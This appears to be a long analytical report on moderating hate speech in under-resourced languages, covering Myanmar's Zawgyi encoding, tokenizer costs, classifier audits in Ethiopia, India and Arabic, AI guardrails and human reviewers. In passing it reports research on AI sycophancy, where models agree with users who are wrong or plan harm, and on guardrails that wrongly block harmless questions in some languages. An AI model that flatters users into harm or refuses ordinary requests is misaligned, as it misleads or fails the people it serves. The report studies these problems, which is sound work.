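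The switch from Zawgyi to Unicode probably did more for Myanmar's minority languages. Zawgyi uses code points that Unicode reserves for languages such as Shan and Mon, so nobody can type those languages in it. Detectors based on hand-written rules also tended to misidentify Shan and Mon text as Zawgyi. Google's old detector made this error and then converted the pages into nonsense. A careless fix for Burmese can therefore make text in smaller languages unreadable.

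Old Zawgyi text is still online. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which introduces a Burmese test of language understanding, warns that any dataset collected from the web may contain Zawgyi text. AI developers who train on such datasets therefore need to convert it too. They could use the same free library to convert users' questions before a model or its guardrail processes them.

### The call to kill that became a rainbow

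In 2018 Facebook had a feature that translated Burmese posts into English. Reuters tried it on a post from August 2017. The post told readers to kill every "kalar" (a slur for Muslims) they saw in Myanmar and to leave none alive. Facebook translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

Facebook replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation is not evidence that a classifier missed the post. But an English-speaking employee who relied on the translation tool would have seen nothing alarming, and a classifier that worked from English translations would have had the same problem.

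The cause of this error is not public. Mixed encodings may have contributed. Facebook's researchers built an experimental Burmese–English translator the following year and had to convert the web text they had collected because it contained both Unicode and Zawgyi, as described in *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019). A shortage of translated examples would also explain the error.

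Facebook withdrew its Burmese translation feature after Reuters' report, according to The Star's *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report* (2018). Facebook later restored it, and in January 2020 apologised when the tool translated Xi Jinping's name as an obscenity (The Jakarta Post, *Facebook apologizes after vulgar translation of Chinese leader's name*, 2020).

### Missing characters and mistaken languages

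Language models have their own difficulties with scripts. Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed list. Developers usually build the list by starting with single characters or bytes, then merging the pair that most often occurs together in a large body of text, many thousands of times over. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) gives the example of "she shakes shoes", in which *s* and *h* merge first. Because English dominates the text, common English words become single tokens, while an Amharic word may remain split into several.

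Some tokenizers lack certain characters. Rest of World's *AI moderation is no match for hate speech in Ethiopian languages* (2023) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology found some multilingual models were missing characters of the Tigrinya alphabet. Such a tokenizer replaces the character, or the word containing it, with a marker meaning "unknown". An insult and a greeting can then look identical to the classifier, which cannot learn to tell them apart however much labelled data it is trained on.

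A tokenizer that lacks a script's characters can look efficient. Churchill and Skiena found that the tokenizer of BERT, a Google model from 2018, used 0.49 times as many tokens for Shan as for English, and they describe this as efficient. The tokenizer was more likely replacing whole Shan words with the unknown marker.

Many newer tokenizers avoid the problem by breaking an unfamiliar character into bytes, the small units computers use to store text, so nothing is lost. Missing characters also don't seem to explain why models behave differently across Indian languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found no unknown characters when prompts in 12 South Asian languages were run through two multilingual tokenizers, yet the safety of models' answers varied by language. This evidence is indirect because those tokenizers did not belong to the ten models tested.

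Software can also mistake one language for another. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 experts who worked on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Tools for collecting posts often labelled text as English when people had typed their language in Latin letters or mixed it with English. Because of this mistake, a platform may send a Tamil threat to its English classifier, and a developer may leave Tamil text out of its Tamil training data.

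The experts also described errors in software that reduces words to their roots. One program turned a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", and the classifier missed it. These practitioners' accounts do not show how often such errors happen.

### How many tokens each language needs

Churchill and Skiena took translations of the same sentences and divided the number of tokens in each language by the number in English. OpenAI's tokenizers improved considerably between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out in 2024.

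| Language | Script | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Devanagari | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 5.89 | 1.72 |
| Shan | Myanmar | 15.33 | 8.10 |

Amharic needed 5.91 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokenizer. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a higher figure, 7.36, for GPT-5, which uses the same tokenizer. It also reports 6.79 for Tigrinya and 2.10 for Oromo, which uses Latin letters. The Amharic figures probably differ because Somide compares tokens per word. Amharic words carry more meaning than English words, so this method overstates how many more tokens Amharic needs to express the same thing, and 5.91 is the better estimate.

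Developers can reduce these ratios. Somide's figure for Amharic falls from 7.36 to 2.47 on Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer. But a customer cannot change the tokenizer of a finished model, and some open-weight models are much worse than the commercial ones. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) puts Bengali at 1.56 times English on GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 times on Qwen2.5's and Mistral's.

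Developers charge business customers by the token, so text that takes more tokens costs more. A model also takes longer to write an answer with more tokens. It can process only a limited number at once, so less of a long Amharic conversation fits.

The evidence that splitting words into more tokens lowers accuracy is mixed. *The Token Tax* (2025) covers ten models and 16 African languages and finds that accuracy tends to be lower where words split into more tokens, though the link was statistically significant in only about half of the tests. Somide found essentially no such correlation across 15 languages. GPT-4o averaged 59 percent on three tests in Amharic but only 37 percent in Wolof, which splits far less. Somide attributes this to the model having seen much more Amharic text. However, the 15-language comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect, because all but one of the languages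 had ratios between 1.35 and 2.26.

### Whether splitting makes models less safe

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a safety effect. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or plan to do harm. In one example, a user who intends to evade taxes asks the model to agree that taxation is theft. The researchers gave six fairly small open-weight models two prepared replies in each of 38 languages, one agreeing and one not, and calculated which reply each model assigned a higher probability.

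Mistral 7B preferred the agreeing reply 28 percent of the time in well-resourced languages and 57 percent of the time in the five languages with the least training data, one of which was Burmese. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24 and 35 percent. In the general-purpose models, this preference tended to be more frequent in languages whose text splits into more tokens.

Shah and colleagues call part of their evidence causal, citing Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. Its tokenizer handles Indian scripts well, and it was no more sycophantic in most Indian languages than in well-resourced ones, but its sycophancy rate rose to 57 percent in the five least-resourced languages. However, Sarvam-M's developer also trained it on more Indian-language text, which could produce the same pattern with any tokenizer.

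The measurements have problems too. A model that understood nothing would choose between two replies roughly at random, so a rate near 50 percent may reflect confusion more than agreement. Confusion would not easily explain the rates above 70 percent that some models reached on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. The researchers also counted tokens per space-separated word, although Burmese, Khmer and Lao writers do not put spaces between words. Their measure of how much the software splits words is therefore least reliable in some of the languages where the models did worst.

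Researchers have shown that splitting raises costs, and have some evidence that it lowers quality, but have not shown that it makes models less safe. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same text with different tokenizers and ask both the same safety questions. A test that needs less computing could build on Churchill and Skiena's work. They added single tokens for characters that Llama 3.2 1B had been splitting, without retraining the model, and found that its internal representations of the sentences often stayed similar. Asking the model safety questions before and after such a change would help separate the effect of splitting from that of scarce training data.

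## Automated detection of harmful content and its errors

Even when software can read a script, engineers still have to train a classifier to recognise hate speech in each language. Facebook built such classifiers for India over several years, and its public account of when it introduced each one conflicts with its leaked documents.

### When the Indian classifiers arrived

The investigators who studied the RSS network complained that Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, but Facebook says it introduced hate speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020. A 2021 Reuters report carried by TechCentral partly reconciles these accounts. A person familiar with the leak told Reuters that the investigators' undated document was from 2021, and a Facebook spokeswoman said the company had added Hindi and Bengali classifiers for violence and incitement that year.

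A classifier detects only the category that engineers trained it for. The investigators described calls to drive out India's Muslims, which could count as hate speech, incitement or both. They may therefore have meant that the incitement classifiers were missing. If so, both accounts are true. But the document does not specify the type of classifier, and a hate speech classifier that worked well should have caught much of this material anyway.

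Facebook's own dates don't fully agree either. In November 2019, for TIME's *Facebook Says It’s Removing More Hate Speech Than Ever Before*, it listed four Indian languages with classifiers, including Bengali and Urdu. But the company has since given a later date for Bengali, and in 2021 employees were still complaining that they had no Urdu classifier. Facebook may have built some classifiers without switching them on, since two officials told TIME that it was holding several new ones back until they made fewer mistakes. The company would not give success rates for individual languages, so even a reliable date would show only that a classifier existed.

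In 2019, Facebook had no classifier for Assamese, which more than 23 million people speak in north-eastern India. Facebook said that training one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples and that it did not have enough. For this reason, the company described Assam as "of particular concern" in an internal planning document before the state election of spring 2021, according to Pratidin Time's *Facebook Was Concerned Of Hate Speech Violations In Assam*.

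Facebook's staff turned to a list of words instead. The Wire, an Indian news site that reviewed the leaked documents, reports that outside researchers gave the company two Assamese slurs in February 2020 to start a list. Staff then began work on limiting the spread of posts containing key hate words. A word list is quick to build, but matching words against it doesn't show how a writer is using them. Some Muslims of Bengali origin have adopted "Miya", an insult for them, in their own poetry, and staff warned in the same documents that moderating by dictionary could suppress such writing.

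In March 2021, before elections in Assam and four other places, Facebook promised to reduce the spread there of content that its "proactive detection technology" identified as likely hate speech, according to Sentinel Assam's *Facebook doubles down on efforts to protect assembly polls*. For posts in Assamese, that technology can have been little more than the word list. The Wire found late that year that Facebook still relied on reviewers and fact-checkers for Assamese. In a 2022 statement, Meta included Assamese among 20 Indian languages with human reviewers, but this doesn't show that it had a classifier for Assamese.

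Money could reduce the shortage of examples. TIME reported that after the expulsion of the Rohingya, Facebook paid for 100 Burmese-speaking moderators, who built a collection of Burmese hate speech by hand so that engineers could train a classifier on it. Academics later did similar work for Assam with far less money. *Annihilate Hates (Task 4, HASOC 2023)* describes a contest that Ghosh, Senapati and Pal organised in 2023, in which research teams built classifiers for Assamese, Bengali and Bodo. Two of the three organisers worked at an institute in Assam.

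### What public tools caught in Ethiopia

Outsiders cannot run Meta's classifiers, so they test public ones. In *From Detection to Counterspeech*, Chala (2026) collected 951 Amharic and Oromo posts that activists, influencers and ordinary users published on Facebook, X and TikTok between 2020 and 2025. Two people labelled each post as hate speech, counterspeech (speech that answers hate speech, often by quoting it) or neutral. Chala then removed unclear cases, leaving 838 posts, of which 597 were hateful.

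Chala ran three tools on them. Perspective is a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. AfroXLMR is a language model adapted to African languages, and Chala trained it on labelled Amharic tweets. Amharic mBERT is a classifier that other developers had already trained to detect Amharic hate speech.

| Tool | Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, on English translations | Amharic | 1.00 | .11 | .20 |
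| Perspective, on English translations | Oromo | 1.00 | .09 | .16 |
| AfroXLMR | Amharic | .91 | .64 | .75 |
| AfroXLMR | Oromo | .94 | .17 | .29 |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | .86 | .56 | .68 |

Perspective supports neither Amharic nor Oromo and rejected every post in its original form. When Chala gave it human English translations, it scored 687 of the 838 posts and caught 52 of the 502 hateful ones among them. AfroXLMR caught 212 of 331 hateful posts in Amharic but only 45 of 266 in Oromo.

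Chala explains the Oromo result by mistakenly stating that AfriHate, the collection of tweets used to train AfroXLMR, contains no Oromo training data. The collection has labelled tweets in 15 African languages, including 3,517 Oromo tweets for training (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), but Chala used only the Amharic ones. The F1 of .29 therefore measures how well a model trained to detect hatred in Amharic detects it in Oromo, a distantly related language with a different script.

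When Muhammad and colleagues trained a similar model on the Oromo tweets, it reached an F1 of .81 for hate speech on other Oromo tweets, compared with .77 when trained and tested on Amharic. Oromo is therefore no harder to classify than Amharic, and in 2025 a developer could have downloaded the data to train an Oromo classifier. Chala's result still matters because a company that adds "Ethiopian" detection by training on Amharic alone would miss most hate speech in Oromo.

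The AfriHate scores probably overstate how well the models would do on a live platform, because the training and test tweets came from the same collection. Amharic mBERT had a reported F1 of .92 on its developers' own data but scored .68 on Chala's posts. Some of that drop may have occurred because Chala masked explicit slurs for ethical reasons, which removed some of the clearest signs of hate speech.

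The audit doesn't show how much hate speech Facebook missed in Ethiopia. Meta's classifiers may be better than the audited tools because Meta has far more posts and past decisions to train them on. But Meta had no classifiers for Amharic or Oromo when the Tigray war began, so the best public tool in the audit would have been an improvement.

### When hateful posts are rare

AfroXLMR's precision of .91 on Amharic suggests that moderators could trust its flags. They could do so only on a platform where most posts are hateful, as 70 percent of Chala's Amharic posts were. Precision depends on how common hateful posts are, on the share of them that the classifier catches, and on the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. With *p* for the first, *r* for recall and *f* for the false alarm rate:

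precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

AfroXLMR caught 64 percent of the hateful Amharic posts and wrongly flagged 20 of the 139 others, or 14 percent. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 Amharic posts and 1 percent are hateful. At those rates, the classifier would catch 64 of the 100 hateful posts and wrongly flag about 1,425 of the 9,900 others, so only about 4 percent of the posts it flagged would be hateful.

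One percent is a high but realistic figure for a tense period. According to The Wire's *Facebook Saw Spikes in Hate Speech in India After CAA Protests*, Facebook's researchers recorded "inflammatory prevalence" of up to 1 percent in Hindi and Urdu. Hate speech is much rarer in calmer conditions. In 2022, Meta put it at 0.02 percent of what people see on Facebook.

The 14 percent false alarm rate probably overstates the rate for ordinary posts. Chala deliberately chose political material, and of AfroXLMR's 20 false alarms on Amharic, 17 were counterspeech and three were neutral posts. Chala does not break down the 139 harmless posts by type, but if about 100 were neutral, the false alarm rate on neutral posts was around 3 percent. The table shows precision at different false alarm rates, assuming recall stays at 64 percent.

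| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Precision if 1% of posts are hateful | Precision if 0.02% are hateful |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 87% | 11% |

A classifier that deletes posts automatically therefore needs a false alarm rate far below 1 percent. Engineers can lower the rate by raising the score at which the classifier acts, but the classifier then misses more hate speech. This is a good reason to hold back a weak classifier, as Facebook's officials said they were doing in 2019, or to use it only to send posts to reviewers. Facebook told TIME that moderators always made the final decision on posts its hate speech algorithms flagged. But in a language with few reviewers, a queue in which 22 of every 23 posts are harmless barely helps.

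Counterspeech is hard for a classifier to recognize because it repeats the words of the hatred it opposes. An Ethiopian who quotes Abiy Ahmed's description of Tigrayans as "weeds" to condemn it writes much the same words as someone who agrees with him. Counterspeech accounted for 20 of Amharic mBERT's 29 false alarms, and Chala reports that the model flagged counterspeech almost as often as hate speech. Even a small number of false alarms may fall mainly on people arguing against violence, some of whom told Chala that they now avoid quoting hateful posts.

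### Wrongful removal in Arabic

In Ethiopia the main error was failing to detect hate speech. In Arabic, Facebook had both detection software and a long list of banned organisations, and it removed a great deal of harmless material. According to one internal document obtained by the Associated Press, the company was "incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic" and so limiting political speech. According to another, overreliance on automated filters in the Middle East had led to "a lot of false positives and a media backlash".

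Facebook's list of dangerous organisations and individuals included Hamas, which governed Gaza, and Hezbollah, which holds seats in Lebanon's parliament. Users could lose a post for criticising, joking about or simply mentioning these groups. During the Gaza war of May 2021, Instagram, which Facebook owns, briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa. The company apologised and said it had confused the mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites, with a terrorist group.

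According to one internal report among these documents, human moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content "77 percent of the time". The phrase is ambiguous, but it probably means that 77 percent of the posts they flagged as terrorist were inoffensive. If they had flagged 77 percent of all inoffensive posts, most Arabic posts would have disappeared from the site. Facebook also found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. The error rate across all Arabic removals was probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they have done nothing wrong.

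Training data can produce the same bias in a classifier. An expert who had worked at Meta told Shahid and colleagues that Western news reports mostly use the phrase "Allahu Akbar" (God is great) in connection with terrorism, although Arabic speakers say it to express everyday joy and sorrow. A model trained on those reports learns that association. More data of this kind would make the error worse, so the amount of text in a language is a poor predictor of how well a classifier will work for its speakers.

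Over-removal and under-detection can also occur in the same language. Facebook's moderation struggled with Yemeni and Libyan Arabic while its filters deleted Palestinian journalism. Changing the removal threshold would have reduced one error while increasing the other, so only a classifier or reviewer that understood the dialects could have reduced both.

### Guardrails around AI models

A guardrail has to cover subjects that a hate speech classifier doesn't, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and it usually has to decide before the user sees an answer. Facebook could use a classifier with poor precision to fill a queue for reviewers. Reviewers can't check a question while the user waits for a reply, so a guardrail with poor precision blocks harmless questions. A developer can have a larger model check what the guardrail flags, but that helps only if the larger model performs better in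 the language.

Developers have also trained most guardrails mainly on English. Mustafa and Wu (2026) observe in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that even tools made for multilingual safety often inherit bias from their data.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to improve detection. SEALGuard, a guardrail for Southeast Asian languages, was trained on 266,000 local and translated prompts in nine languages. Its rate of stopping harmful prompts was 48 percent higher than that of Meta's LlamaGuard. SEALGuard's developers trained it on the collection they had built as a benchmark, so the comparison may overstate its advantage, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

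LionGuard 2 is a small classifier for Singapore, where people mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil in a variety known as Singlish. Its developers added categories of harm specific to Singapore and trained it on code-switched text. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. Adding translated training examples made it worse. This is evidence against relying on translation, the cheapest way to extend an English guardrail to another language.

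CultureGuard addresses the shortage of examples by using language models to write safety examples adapted to each culture. An existing classifier filtered these examples, and native speakers checked the results. A guardrail trained on 386,000 of them in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai, did better outside English than guardrails trained on translated English data. It also worked in some languages absent from its training data. Facebook had no such method in 2019, when it was waiting for enough Assamese users to report hateful posts. But a model that writes poor Assamese will also write poor training examples, so the method should help least in the languages with the least text.

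These results mostly measure how well guardrails catch harmful content. Wrongful blocking deserves as much attention because most people who use an AI assistant ask harmless questions. For example, some developers use filters that reject text to which a language model assigns a low probability, since automatically generated attacks often look like gibberish. A model trained on little Bengali can assign an equally low probability to ordinary Bengali text, so such a filter could block a question about school fees.

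### Translating into English first

A company with a good English classifier could translate every post or prompt into English and classify the translation, instead of collecting examples in a hundred languages. Bell and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that translating first worked better than multilingual classifiers for most under-resourced languages. Yet Perspective caught only a tenth of the hate speech in Chala's English translations. People had made those translations, so machine translation errors could not explain the misses.

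The two findings are less contradictory than they seem, partly because they compare translation with different tools. Bell and colleagues compared it with multilingual classifiers, which are often weak in any one under-resourced language. In Chala's audit, the tool that clearly beat translation was trained on thousands of labelled Amharic examples. For Oromo, where no tool had labelled examples, both approaches did badly, with an F1 of .16 for translation and .29 for the model trained on Amharic.

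Perspective may also have been a poor choice of English classifier. It is built to detect rude or aggressive comments, while much Ethiopian hate speech relies on proverbs, religious phrases and shifting names for ethnic groups, which can sound polite in English. Its perfect precision suggests that it flagged only the most blatant posts, so a lower threshold might have caught many more, though with some false alarms. A modern language model given the same translations and an explanation of Ethiopian politics would probably do better.

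Translation can hide harm, as when Facebook's software turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into a remark about a rainbow. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work in which harmful requests changed meaning in translation and multilingual safety systems then missed them. Because ordinary translation tends to soften insults, other researchers have built translation methods designed to preserve their offensiveness.

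Translating posts before classifying them is a reasonable temporary measure for a language that has decent machine translation but no labelled examples. Training a classifier on a few thousand labelled examples in the language itself seems to work better. Facebook could have translated Amharic posts this way while it built an Amharic classifier, provided it kept the original text for reviewers who could read it.

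### Language models as moderators

Large language models are another way to deal with the shortage of examples. A moderator can give a model a written rule and a post and ask whether the post breaks the rule, without training a classifier. Muhammad and colleagues tried this in all 15 AfriHate languages with nine open models and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave each model definitions of hate speech and abuse and in some tests added labelled examples to the prompt.

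The table compares GPT-4o, given 20 examples, with a version of AfroXLMR trained on the tweets in all 15 languages together. The scores are F1 for hate speech alone.

| Language | Hateful tweets in AfriHate | Trained classifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | .85 | .64 |
| Oromo | 2,293 | .80 | .73 |
| Amharic | 2,246 | .78 | .68 |
| Hausa | 343 | .73 | .41 |
| Yoruba | 150 | .12 | .53 |
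| Zulu | 147 | .80 | .68 |

The trained classifier, which is tiny by current standards, did better in five of these six languages. GPT-4o did much better in Yoruba, and Muhammad and colleagues suggest that prompting a language model may work better where a language has too few hateful examples to train on. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifier did well in Zulu, which had even fewer hateful examples. Training on all the languages together seems to have helped in Zulu, where a classifier trained on that language alone scored .69.

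Open models did much better with a few examples. Llama 3.1 70B averaged .37 across the languages and all three categories (hateful, abusive and neutral) with only definitions, and .55 with five examples. Using 20 examples added only about .02 more. Someone who speaks the language could write five examples in an afternoon, so a company that uses a model as a moderator has little good reason not to provide them.

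Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, and current ones would probably score higher, perhaps above the trained classifier in some languages. They can also use context that a small classifier isn't given, such as the post someone is replying to, which should help them recognize counterspeech. But they cost more per post, and one used as a guardrail may miss the same harmful content as the assistant it protects.

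Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models built on their data for automated removal. Because the risk of false alarms is high, they want native or near-native speakers to make the decision. The base-rate figures support this advice where removal is the only option. The figures matter less if the software only ranks posts for reviewers, who would still find hateful posts far faster with a classifier that has 18 percent precision than by reading at random.

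### What holds local tools back

AfriHate shows that a usable classifier can need little labelled data. Most of its languages have between 2,500 and 4,800 training tweets, far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands of examples that Facebook described in 2019. Developers can use so few because they now start from a model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text in many languages. Facebook's own researchers published such a model, XLM-RoBERTa, around 2020. A few thousand labelled posts might therefore have produced a rough Assamese classifier in time for the 2021 election.

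Collecting even a few thousand tweets was hard. Twitter's search service could filter for only two of the 15 languages, Amharic and Tigrinya. For the others, the team searched by keyword, account and location, and asked social media influencers to collect insults from their followers. Many keywords also had innocent uses. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so most of the Hausa tweets the team first collected were harmless.

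Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 experts, who described data access as a major obstacle. Platforms used to let researchers download public posts, but Meta, X and Reddit have restricted this, and TikTok offers access only to researchers in the United States and Europe. A TikTok employee said companies had become more protective of their data after ChatGPT's release because they wanted it for their own models. Some academics now copy posts by hand or ask people to donate their WhatsApp messages, while others have given up studying online harm in their region.

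A classifier also needs new data because hateful language changes. A Swahili researcher recalled that people spread hatred around Kenya's 2007 election with the word "madoadoa" (spots). By the 2022 election, they had adopted a phrase from a popular song, "sipangwi" (I am not told what to do). A classifier trained on posts from the earlier election would not have flagged the phrase, and the researcher had no access to the posts that would have shown the change.

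Money and computing power were also short. Engineers in Kenya and Tanzania could not buy the necessary chips locally and relied on contacts in the United States for access to them. A researcher in Peru depended on volunteers to label Quechua text, which took months. Small firms complained that large companies wanted their tools and datasets only for free, and a Quechua linguist said that Google had proposed that her group work as volunteers. The firms have a financial interest in making this complaint, but academics with nothing to sell described the same lack of funds.

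Several experts thought the large companies had also chosen the wrong methods. The linguist reported much better results in Quechua with a tokenizer that followed the language's grammar, and with translation software that used grammatical rules. Industry employees replied that large models spare people from reading distressing material, and that their companies had largely dropped the older linguistic approaches. Grammar-based tools seem most useful for languages such as Quechua, which have good linguists but little text. For Amharic and Oromo, the AfriHate results suggest that labelled examples matter more.

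AI developers already have the questions people ask their models in Swahili or Tamil. With users' consent and names removed, they could pay local teams to label a sample, then train guardrails on the labeled data. Shahid and colleagues mention one such partnership, in which the AI company Cohere worked with HausaNLP, a Nigerian research group, to add African-language datasets to its Aya model.

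## Reviewers and labellers who know the language

Training a classifier and checking what it flags both require people who can read the posts and recognise which are hateful. For years, Facebook had almost nobody who could do either job in Burmese.

### Facebook's Burmese reviewers

In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015. Reuters learned this from messages that employees had posted in a private group for staff and Myanmar activists. Most reviewers of posts from Myanmar were English speakers working in Manila. One of them recalled that when the team couldn't read a possible hate speech post, they told Facebook and left the company to deal with it.

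| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Active users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | about 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | about 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | 18 million, if unchanged since June | about 180,000 |

In 2014 the ratio was simply the number of users in the country, since there was only one reviewer. Facebook planned to have at least 100 by the end of 2018, and had hired 99 by early November, according to Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*. Before the 2020 election the team had more than 120 people, as a spokesperson said in KrASIA's *Is Myanmar prepared to combat hoaxes on Facebook for the upcoming election?*

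*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) puts the number of Facebook's outsourced moderators at more than 15,000 worldwide. If the number was similar in 2018, when Facebook had 2.2 billion users, it had roughly one moderator for every 150,000 users. Myanmar's ratio was therefore close to the average by the end of that year, but the country needed far more moderators than average because its army had just expelled the Rohingya.

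Ethiopia had a comparable shortage of fact-checkers, who rate false news but do not enforce the hate speech rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Facebook's two partner organisations there had five staff in total for seven million users, or one for every 1.4 million.

### Twenty-nine seconds per post

By 2018 most of the Burmese reviewers worked in Kuala Lumpur for Accenture, a professional services firm. Reviewers there earned about $850 to $1,000 a month, often through temporary staffing agencies. They typically signed one-year contracts and agreed not to reveal that Facebook was the client.

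Former reviewers told Reuters that they had each often judged 1,000 or more items a day, although the number had since fallen. A thousand items in an eight-hour shift leaves about 29 seconds for each, and some reviewers said they'd had only a few seconds. They worked through a queue of posts, mostly ones that users had reported, rather than searching for hate speech themselves, and they were trained to err on the side of leaving posts up.

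Facebook replied that it did not require reviewers to evaluate a set number of posts and that it encouraged them "to take the time they need". But years later, moderators at several outsourcing companies told Elswah and colleagues that they had to make 700 to 1,000 decisions a day and were paid less if they fell short. Both accounts could be true if the contractors set the targets. Such high quotas can't have applied to everyone, because Elswah and colleagues cite a total of about 3 million posts a day for Facebook's 15,000 moderators, or 200 each.

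### What the 2018 programme achieved

Facebook measured its progress in Myanmar by the proactive rate, the share of the hate speech it acted on that it had found before any user reported it. The rate rose from 13 percent in late 2017 to the 52 percent that Su reported for the second quarter of 2018. Warofka gave the figure for the following quarter, and a Facebook official gave Mizzima the figure for late 2019. *How Facebook Is Preparing for Myanmar's 2020 Election* (Frankel, 2020) added two more. The last two columns of the table are derived from the first two.

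| Quarter | Items acted on | Proactive rate | Found by Facebook | Reported by users first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | 64,000 | 63% | 40,000 | 24,000 |
| Q4 2019 | about 50,000 | 85% | 42,500 | 7,500 |
| Q1 2020 | 51,000 | 83% | 42,000 | 9,000 |
| Q2 2020 | 280,000 | 97.8% | 274,000 | 6,000 |

Between late 2018 and early 2020, the proactive rate rose by 20 percentage points, but the number of items Facebook found by itself hardly changed. The rate rose because Facebook acted on far fewer user-reported posts. Perhaps it was finding those posts before users could report them, or users had given up on reporting.

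The new reviewers' contribution to the improvement in 2018 also cannot be isolated, because Facebook was hiring them and introducing new detection tools in the same months. Su credits "detection technology and people" together. The two also depend on each other, so separating their effects would require a period in which only one changed.

In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than five times as many items as in the previous quarter. Its team had grown by only about a fifth in almost two years, so hiring can't explain the increase. Frankel credits investment in detection technology, though a rise in hate speech before the election may also have contributed.

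By late 2018, reviewing time was probably no longer the main limit on removals. At 1,000 decisions a day each, 60 reviewers could have judged 64,000 posts in just over a day, while Facebook acted on that many in a quarter. Reviewers also had to deal with nudity, fraud and mistaken reports, but they would still have had plenty of time. Finding the posts and judging them correctly were harder problems.

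Human Rights Myanmar's monitoring also doesn't show what reviewers contributed, because Facebook displays the same notice whether software, a reviewer or the author deleted a post.

### Dialect and slang in the Tigray war

A reviewer who can read a post may still misjudge it. To study what else reviewers need to know, researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) asked seven people with close knowledge of the Tigray war to label posts from Twitter. *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes how the researchers collected 5.5 million tweets about the war by keyword and wrote a codebook based on the platform's rules. The seven, who included journalists, activists and a former moderator, then labelled random batches of up to 55 tweets a week. They labelled 340 tweets in total over four months, according to Business & Human Rights Resource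 Centre's *Ethiopia*.

They initially disagreed about 71 percent of the posts. After several rounds of discussion, they still disagreed about 40 percent.

Some of the disagreement was about dialect. In Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, Nuredin Ali, a member of the research team, gives the example of "Woyane". In Tigrinya the word means "revolutionary", but elsewhere in Ethiopia and in Eritrea, people may use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a political party, or for Tigrayans in general. Platforms protect ethnic groups from attacks that they allow against parties, so a reviewer has to work out where a post's author comes from and whom the author means.

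Iyer also reports that the journalists were better at spotting misinformation, while the activists recognised slurs that others missed. Some of the words people used to dehumanise Tigrayans were too new to be in the codebook.

Burmese slang causes similar trouble. For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), researchers took 128 Burmese hate terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced online list. Three local experts removed 56 of them because they depended too much on context and could have brought in many harmless posts. A company that used the list without consulting anyone in Myanmar would have searched for those terms too.

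High rates of disagreement can make individual labellers seem less reliable than they are. In *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), five Amharic speakers labelled each of about 8,300 tweets, and all five agreed on only 39 percent. That would happen if each labeller independently chose the most common label 83 percent of the time, because 0.83⁵ is about 0.39. The 83 percent figure is only a rough guide, since real labellers are not independent and some tweets are much harder than others.

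Careful labelling can partly make up for a shortage of text. Mustafa and Wu describe a contest in which the best classifier for Bodo, a small language of north-eastern India, scored an F1 of .85, compared with .81 for English. The Bodo labellers agreed with one another much more often than the English ones. The Bodo posts were also easier to judge, which probably explains some of the difference in both agreement and scores.

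### Reviewers' own loyalties

Companies often settle disagreements among reviewers by majority vote. This works well when reviewers make independent mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. But if two of them share a prejudice against the people a post attacks, they will outvote the third, however well the third understands the post.

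The DAIR researchers interviewed 15 people who had moderated for a large platform through an outsourcing company. They described how, under majority voting, the "larger ethnic or gender group consistently wins", whether or not its members are right. When the researchers applied majority voting to their own experts' labels, 51 percent of the results differed from those the experts reached by discussion.

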